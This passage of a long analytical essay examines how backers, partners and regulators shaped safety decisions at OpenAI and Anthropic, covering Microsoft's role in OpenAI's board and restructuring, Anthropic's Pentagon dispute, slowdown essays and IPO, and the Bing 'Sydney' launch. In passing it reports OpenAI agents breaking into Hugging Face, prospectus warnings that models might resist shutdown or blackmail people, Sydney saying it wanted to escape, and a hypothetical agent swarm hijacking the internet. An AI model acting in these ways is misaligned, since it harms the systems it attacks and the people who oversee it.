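Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to Atkins. He said in a deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. GeekWire reported that he testified at the trial that Microsoft, by backing OpenAI, had been "taking a massive dependency" on it. A company that depends on one supplier for its most important technology has good reason to want that supplier to return to normal operation, whoever was right about Altman's candour.

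### Choosing the new directors

While negotiating his return, Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. An unredacted version of the messages came out at the trial, according to GeekWire. Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no". Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and acknowledged in court that he had opposed both candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

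Microsoft's executives suggested about a dozen other people, mostly current or former business executives. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, is the only one of them on the nonprofit's board today. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky", but Summers joined anyway, alongside the technology executive Bret Taylor and D'Angelo. GeekWire described Microsoft's role as "something closer to a shadow veto". That seems right for candidates linked to Microsoft's rivals but too strong for the others. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

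Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in safety. He replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to prevent OpenAI from blowing up. Nadella wasn't asking for less safety work, but he wasn't looking for directors with safety expertise either. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), released the week the board changed, called the changes "a first essential step" toward more stable and well-informed governance.

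A board chosen mainly for stability might be slower to dismiss a chief executive, even one who withheld safety information. It might also be more competent at running a company, and therefore better at getting that information. The messages don't show which effect was larger.

### Money that depended on restructuring

OpenAI's next investors made their terms more explicit. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including $750 million from Microsoft, according to press reports cited by the FTC. The new investors reportedly received notes that could turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a $40 billion round, of which $20 billion depended on OpenAI restructuring and removing the cap on investors' returns by the end of the year.

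SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that in October 2025 SoftBank approved a $22.5 billion payment on condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring. Fortune (2025) adds that money promised by Thrive and other venture funds also depended on it.

None of these investors could vote to change OpenAI's structure, but they could make it expensive to keep. Refusing to change it would have cost OpenAI $20 billion, more than the $13 billion Microsoft had invested over five years, according to Courthouse News. The nonprofit's directors could still say no, but they would have had to explain to their staff how the company would pay for chips.

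OpenAI also needed consent from others to restructure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's 2019 approval rights covered the plan. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court.

OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed the company to reconsider, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It still dropped the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI said had made sense when a single developer looked likely to dominate.

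The investors paid in full even though the nonprofit kept control, because their condition was met once they had ordinary shares with no limit on profits. This suggests that returns mattered more to them than removing the nonprofit. But they had also seen the nonprofit's board fire Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstate him within days, and may have concluded that its control wasn't much of an obstacle.

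### The October 2025 recapitalisation

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the owners as of that date.

| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
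| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | About $235 billion |

Microsoft's stake was worth roughly ten times the $13 billion it had invested. Even if a cap of 100 times had applied to all of that money, the cap would have cost Microsoft nothing unless OpenAI's value grew almost tenfold again. Removing the cap therefore made little difference to anyone's wealth in 2025. But if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, investors will receive profits that would have gone to the nonprofit.

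The Foundation received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The warrant replaces part of what the Foundation might have received under the cap, but it gives the Foundation a reason to want very fast growth. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents this as an advantage, because a more valuable OpenAI gives the Foundation more to spend on its work. The Foundation has started with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. But a safety decision that halved OpenAI's value would now cost the Foundation about $65 billion.

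Microsoft consented in an agreement announced on the same day. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies. The announced terms gave Microsoft no power over safety testing.

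### The attorneys general's conditions

Attorneys General Jennings of Delaware and Bonta of California were not investors in OpenAI, but their power to object gave them influence over its restructuring. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments she secured, and OpenAI signed a memorandum with similar terms with the California Attorney General (2025).

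The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, through a special class of stock, Class N. A sale of the company or a change to its mission also needs the Foundation's approval. OpenAI's charter also commits directors to considering only the mission when they decide safety and security issues.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The restructuring gave the committee's powers a firmer legal basis. They had previously come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, but the company must now sign a contract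 giving the committee an effective right to approve its safety decisions.

OpenAI also agreed to publish an annual report on its progress toward its mission, which is more than Delaware law requires. Senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The state can take disputes over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and the agreement doesn't limit other cases, such as California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

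CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics quickly found weaknesses in the deal, and several are visible in the text of the memorandum. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, but it doesn't need the state's permission. It can also change the safety committee's authority after giving notice. The Foundation controls the company only while it keeps its Class N stock, which its own board can decide to give up. The memorandum gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them, so other shareholders could have some say in removals.

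At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also served on the company's board. A second director had to leave the company's board by late October 2026. Directors who sit on both boards must set aside shareholders' interests on safety questions but consider them on other questions, so much depends on how they classify a question. A delay to a model, for example, could be a safety measure or a commercial decision. The memorandum requires annual training on these duties, which the company's compliance officer helps provide.

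The committee's formal power to halt a release is stronger than any safety right an investor is known to have obtained. The committee is also less likely to face a staff revolt than the 2023 board was, because delaying a model doesn't threaten everyone's job. But the committee isn't required to publish its decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it has objected or whether the company followed its advice.

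### New terms in 2026

In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced another agreement. Its effect is clearest in the rights that depended on AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to models after AGI | OpenAI could cut it off | Continues until 2032, with safety guardrails | Continues until 2032, without exclusivity |
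| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | No longer affects Microsoft's rights |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Could end at AGI | Continue until the panel confirms AGI | Continue until 2030, up to a total cap |

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the AGI clause. This is the clearest case of a backer negotiating the removal of one of the nonprofit's original protections. The clause had kept the most powerful technology outside a commercial licence, so losing it weakened the nonprofit's say over who could profit from AGI.

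The effect on safety is less clear. The safety committee oversees OpenAI and the companies it controls, which don't include Microsoft. The published terms don't settle whether Microsoft could use a finished model under its licence if the committee blocked it. Models meant only for research or internal use were a separate category in the 2025 agreement, and in 2026 OpenAI began to phase out sharing that research with Microsoft, which would reduce the problem for models OpenAI never intended to sell.

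OpenAI also gained new backers in February 2026, when Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI seeks $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). By the end of March the round had reached $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. New shares made up about 14% of the company, so if Microsoft and the Foundation bought none of them, their stakes fell to about 23% and 22%. On that assumption, Microsoft's stake was worth about $197 billion, not the $135 billion that news reports still used in April.

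These purchases didn't give Amazon or Nvidia the power to choose directors. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation must approve almost any new shares that carry votes for directors. A future board that fell out with one large investor could also seek funding from others.

OpenAI's bargaining position has weakened since the autumn. In September it sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By 1 December, after postponing its listing, it was struggling to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against Anthropic's $567 million. The reported terms concern the price, amount and deadline, but OpenAI still has the need for money that made the conditions of 2024 and 2025 work.

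### What the backers asked for

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He filed his lawsuit in 2024, and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the deadlines for his claims as between August 2021 and August 2022. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The dismissal left OpenAI's structure unchanged. Musk said he would appeal.

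In the messages and testimony that GeekWire describes, Microsoft asked for revenue, access to technology and directors without ties to its competitors, but none of its executives asked OpenAI to shorten a safety test or drop a safety commitment. Musk's lawyers had good reason to use such a request if they had found one, so its absence is some evidence that Microsoft didn't make one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the case was mainly about money and the nonprofit's mission, and executives also spoke on the phone. The conditions attached to the 2024 and 2025 funding likewise concerned the company's structure and investors' returns.

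The argument that backers weakened safety therefore rests on the effects of what they did ask for. The events of 2023 gave later directors cause to hesitate before firing a chief executive for any reason. Removing the profit cap restored investors' interest in very large gains, although it has had little financial effect so far. OpenAI also lost the power the AGI clause gave it, which it had never used. However, the restructuring that investors demanded allowed two attorneys general to put the safety committee's powers into binding agreements.

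SoftBank made billions of dollars of its funding conditional on OpenAI removing a limit on profits. Investors could have set a similar condition for safety, such as giving an independent committee the right to halt a release, but that requirement came from state attorneys general.

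## What investors did when safety commitments threatened revenue

OpenAI's backers negotiated mainly over money, technology and corporate structure, so their demands show little about how investors behave when a safety commitment threatens sales. Anthropic's investors faced that situation twice in 2026. In February and March, the company refused terms the Pentagon wanted. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

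### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon had asked AI companies to make their models available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wanted written exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defence officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because both were already illegal, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026), a report for Semafor. Laws can change, though, and a contract would have let Anthropic object for itself, so the two sides disagreed more than that account suggests. Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026) describes messages, which came out in court in the summer, in which Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, argued over whether a developer may forbid the military a particular use of its model.

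On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". He said government contractors would then have to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of their business. Anthropic answered that he had authority only over defence contracts and that it would go to court. President Trump told federal agencies the same day to drop Anthropic within six months, and OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to do classified work for the Pentagon.

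Investors worried more about losing the Pentagon's contractors as customers than about losing the Pentagon itself. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and in early March its annual sales rate was about $19 billion. If a fifth of that business revenue came from government contractors, Hegseth's version of the ban would have put about $3 billion a year at risk. Some investors also feared that other customers would avoid Anthropic to stay on good terms with the administration.

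### What the backers did

Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say* relied on seven, though only one or two described each contact. Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026) added a public letter from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group.

| Backer | What it did | Evidence |
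|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei | Two people, Reuters |
| Amazon | Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth | Two people briefed on the meeting, Albergotti |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq, venture capital firms | Contacted Anthropic's executives | Two people, Reuters |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq | Discussed possible solutions with other investors | One person, Reuters |
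| Some unnamed investors | Asked contacts in the Trump administration to calm things down | Two people, Reuters |
| Amazon and Nvidia, as members of the trade group | The group wrote that the possible label concerned it | Public letter, Reuters |

Investors told Anthropic's executives that they still supported the company and wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon. Some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of building good relationships with them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Neither Reuters nor Semafor reported that an investor had asked him to allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or had threatened to withhold money.

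However, anonymous sources choose what to reveal. An investor who had privately urged Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms would have had little reason to mention it that week, when his refusal was winning the company customers. "A solution" could also have meant major concessions. The reports are good evidence that some backers disliked how Amodei defended the limits, but they don't establish that those backers would have defended the limits themselves.

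OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is relevant to whether better diplomacy could have worked for Anthropic. Sam Altman said that the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy". Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, said its red lines were the same as Anthropic's "at this point in time". If the Pentagon really accepted equivalent limits from a more agreeable supplier, the critical investors had a point, because Anthropic might have kept the work without conceding anything. If OpenAI's limits merely restated current law, Anthropic would have lost the independent check it wanted by accepting them. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government said it could accept no restrictions, which supports the second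 interpretation.

### Silence, and the cost of giving in

The investors' silence had several possible causes, although Semafor's headline suggests that they abandoned Anthropic. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might anger the administration. Another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

Amazon also had interests on both sides. It owned a large stake in Anthropic, which was the biggest user of its Trainium chips and had done its classified government work through Amazon's cloud. A public quarrel with Hegseth could have damaged Amazon's government business, while a broad ban on Anthropic could have damaged its investment and chip business. The trade group's letter let Amazon and Nvidia object without exposing either company. It criticized the use of a security label "in response to a procurement dispute" and did not name Anthropic. Any large supplier would oppose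 that kind of punishment, whatever it thought of autonomous weapons.

Some investors thought that giving in would cost money too. They told Reuters that Amodei couldn't be seen to give in without alienating employees and the consumers who had flocked to Claude because of his stance. On Monday 2 March, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and supporters had written thanks in chalk outside the company's San Francisco offices.

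In this dispute, the commercial case for safety worked in Anthropic's favour because the public took its side. If users had wanted Anthropic to help the military without conditions, the same reasoning would have led those investors to recommend giving in.

### The courts and the damage

In August a judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech about AI safety. On 25 September, in a case about a parallel designation, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data from it, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting that the majority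 had let the Pentagon act without any prior process.

The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the judges to rule. Constantin reports that its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of the work and expected to move the rest by the end of the month.

Anthropic's other business grew anyway. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that by the end of July the company's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, over three times the level at which investors had been alarmed. The heavy loss they feared never came, so the episode is a weaker test of their support than it looked in March. Nobody knows how long that support would have lasted if customers had left.

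### The September call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

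Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The other steps needed its competitors or governments to act as well. Amodei stressed that he wasn't proposing a halt to training.

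When the essay came out, Anthropic had confidentially filed its prospectus and was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Hindustan Times reported speculation that the company would have to amend the filing, and that its underwriters (the banks selling the shares) might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. Shares in AI-related companies around the world fell the following Monday.

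Anthropic's investors seemed unworried. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, which had co-led the latest funding round, posted: "Anthropic will IPO. The market knows how to price risk." Gerstner owned shares whose value depended on a successful listing, so he had a reason to sound calm. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson with no apparent stake in the listing, told CNBC that investors might not mind the calls for a slowdown because the companies weren't offering to cancel their listings, stop buying computing power or stop training models.

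### Why people doubted both companies

Critics suspected that the slowdown Amodei was asking for would suit Anthropic. Hindustan Times argued that slower progress at the frontier would barely affect Anthropic's revenue, since its models were already more than good enough for its business customers. A slowdown could even help Anthropic if it also held back the makers of free, openly available models, who were winning its customers by charging less.

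Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom but pointed out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning the race. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, took Amodei's essay at face value but noted that some readers saw "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Anthropic had also agreed to buy $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August. These purchases are only limited evidence against the company, because much of the computing would serve customers of existing models and some could be used for safety research.

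David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought it important to slow down, they should simply do it. Amodei can answer that a company slowing down alone would fall behind its rivals, but that argument also lets a company propose a slowdown without giving anything up until everybody agrees. Trump rejected the idea within a day, saying "Whoever wins AI wins."

OpenAI's position also looked convenient. In an interview that *Fortune* published on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". His reason was plausible, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and anyone selling its shares would have had to explain the incident to buyers. But Hindustan Times reported that the company had already indicated it probably wouldn't be ready until the next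 year. If so, Altman gave up little by waiting, and he made his rival's plans look reckless.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Sam Altman whether the company's approach was safe. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes his answer: "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." Two days earlier he had promised that OpenAI would go public "at some point". Postponing OpenAI's listing may have become more expensive since then, because by December the company was struggling to raise $20 billion privately, while Anthropic had raised more than five times that amount by going public.

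### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risk warnings fill 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to prevent it. It also warned that, because its models were now helping with its research, progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new ones. An accident at any frontier developer, it added, could bring a public backlash and new rules that would hurt Anthropic even if its own models had not caused it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that the risks also included the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

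It is hard to tell how much of this was candour. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that a company's disclosures, once approved by the regulator, limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. A company with good lawyers will therefore list every danger it can think of. Thezvi complained that the prospectus still played down the danger, mentioning extinction only briefly and treating control of AI as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

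In one warning to investors, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier system (the long first stage of building it) "for more than a month" while it improved its defences against model theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company said such measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. Anyone who bought shares at the listing could therefore have known about the delay.

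### What Anthropic slowed down alone

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei went further in a second essay. He said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

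Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were following them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

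Anthropic slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals, although thezvi had read the prospectus as ruling that out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes gives something up in the near term to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

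Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more suspicious. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. The company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work, exempt from the 14-day rule. Meanwhile, Anthropic released all the products that brought in money that quarter, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing.

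According to the blog, some delay took place, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could in principle confirm the dates if the company let them publish their findings. The staff transfers are more persuasive than the delay. Anthropic moved over 100 people out of the teams that build models, giving up labor that rivals would pay heavily for, although it can move them back.

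### The listing

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78. It priced them at $83 on 18 November and sold 956 million, far more than it first planned. Altimeter asked for $5 billion of stock, one sign of how strong demand was.

News reports give three different totals for the money raised. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives $81 billion, which combines about $79 billion from the company's shares and about $2 billion from 23 million shares sold by the founders. The $107 billion reported elsewhere also includes $26 billion in private sales. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* gives $93.5 billion, citing CNBC, which would fit if the underwriters had used an option to buy 15% more shares, a common size for such options.

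The price was high compared with the planned range, though lower than people had hoped in September. Around the time Anthropic published its prospectus, some current and prospective investors cut their estimate of its value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian report that cites Reuters. The call for a slowdown was probably not the main cause, because the cut came more than a month after Amodei's first essay, when investors were doubting whether the industry's spending on AI would pay off. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and the listing.

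### The share price up to early December

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the stock lost most of its opening gain within about half an hour on its first day of trading. By the fourth day it had closed below the offering price, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). It then recovered faster than it had fallen, based on later prices in the German-language article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

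| Date | Price | News that day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Sold at $83 | Offering price announced |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | First day of trading; the Nasdaq fell 2.3% |
| 25 November | Fell as low as $73.85 | |
| 27 November | Closed at $91.88 | |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45, up 15.9% | Second essay, index funds buying, optimistic forecasts, encryption research |
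| 3 December | Closed at $121.04, up 8.3% | Big technology companies called for faster adoption of stronger encryption |
| 4 December | Closed at $126.00, up 4.1% | Other AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI had missed revenue targets |

*Anthropic Aktie* reports that investors took the six-week delay as a sign of strength, but other events on 30 November may also have contributed to that day's jump in the share price. MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading, so those funds had to buy the stock whatever they thought of Amodei's essay. Analysts at the investment bank Baird started covering the company with a target price of $125, and an analyst at GF Securities predicted strong sales growth. Anthropic also published research in which its AI made progress on the mathematics behind modern encryption.

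Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. That rise is probably a better measure of the reaction to the essay than the 15.9% gain at the close, when the index funds had to buy. However, other traders could have bought early in anticipation of the funds' purchases.

### Approval, indifference or disbelief

Even if investors were paying close attention, their disapproval of a six-week delay would have been hard to see in Anthropic's share price. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were about $17 billion, or roughly $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by a fifth, the delay costs about $1.6 billion, or 0.1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's shares often move by more than that in a few minutes. The delay would matter to investors only if it let a rival take the lead for good. If that risk cut Anthropic's expected value by 5%,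 investors would lose $75 billion, and the price should have fallen on the news unless something else outweighed it. It didn't fall, so most buyers probably don't expect Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay.

Investors' indifference to safety therefore explains much of their behavior. Those who bought at $83 paid more than the company had asked, though they could read about both the delay and the possible end of humanity in the same document. Most later gains also followed news unrelated to safety. On 4 December the stock reached a record while the chip makers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each lost about 8%, because investors thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI in sales, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026).

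Luria's disbelief is consistent with all of this. An investor who assumed that Anthropic would never give up much money for safety would have bought the shares just as eagerly as one who admired its caution. Investors may also approve, though perhaps partly for commercial reasons. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to every frontier developer, and a company that already has the leading model could welcome a rule that makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

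Investors showed no sign of sharing safety advocates' alarm about Anthropic. Days before the company's stock market listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. An extension would test public shareholders better than anything so far, because it wasn't in the prospectus and could last long enough to affect sales. It might also be announced on a day when index funds don't have to buy the shares, although Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100, another widely tracked index, on 21 December.

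## How cloud partners and parent companies affect releases and reach

Cloud partners and parent companies are involved with a new model before its release, while shareholders usually learn about it when everyone else does and can only buy or sell in response. Partners and parent companies build models into their own products, sell them to their own customers and sometimes help decide whether a model is ready. They also rent chips to developers under contracts so large that a developer can pay for them only if a great many people use its models.

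A partner has the most control when the model runs inside its own product. When Microsoft puts an OpenAI model into its search engine, Microsoft chooses the launch date, the number of users and the instructions the model runs under. When a partner resells a model, the developer still decides what to offer and the partner supplies the customers. FTC staff found both arrangements in the partnerships they studied. By early September 2026, Microsoft was selling GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, through its Foundry service, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through resale on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Mint's *Explained*. If Anthropic found a serious flaw in a model, it would have to get those partners to withdraw it too, and they would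 lose sales.

### The launch of Bing's chatbot

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot, to a limited number of users. Microsoft (2024) lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind it. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 under its own name until 14 March, so the public first used the model in an investor's product.

Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI advised Microsoft not to hurry and warned that it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead with the integration, and within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft said long conversations could confuse the model and limited how many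 questions a user could ask in a row.

Kevin Scott of Microsoft told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft may have had a warning before the launch. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, about eleven weeks earlier, by a user in India who wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm the exchange, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and that it had been testing such a feature in India since late 2020. Semafor criticised the company for not revealing the tests at first. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who drew attention to the post, wrote that the Microsoft employee who answered it had no idea what was going on, so the warning may never have reached the people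 planning the launch.

Microsoft had its own reason to hurry because Google dominated search. Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the launch had forced Google to abandon its caution. In this case, a backer's rivalry in its own business affected a developer's release schedule, whereas arguments about racing usually focus on competition between developers.

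OpenAI was not always more cautious than Microsoft. It had launched ChatGPT ten weeks before Bing's chatbot without telling some of its own directors. The harm from Bing was mild, mainly unsettled users and bad publicity, and Microsoft could respond by shortening conversations. If a partner rushed out a more dangerous model, the developer might not be able to correct the problem afterwards.

### The Deployment Safety Board

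Microsoft and OpenAI already had a process for catching such faults. In a 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its later use in a product. The board reviewed a record of the risks prepared by staff, including what happened when testers tried to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate check on the finished product. The paper lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the process.

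Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, thought the company's safety procedures and board rarely slowed anything down. In a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald, he said colleagues had told him that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from OpenAI's board. Some OpenAI employees believed that version contained GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

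Microsoft at first denied that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the India tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. After the story ran, its author, Roose, reported that Microsoft had reversed itself and confirmed the unapproved tests. The launch did go ahead, but the claim that the board then allowed it rests on Kokotajlo's word.

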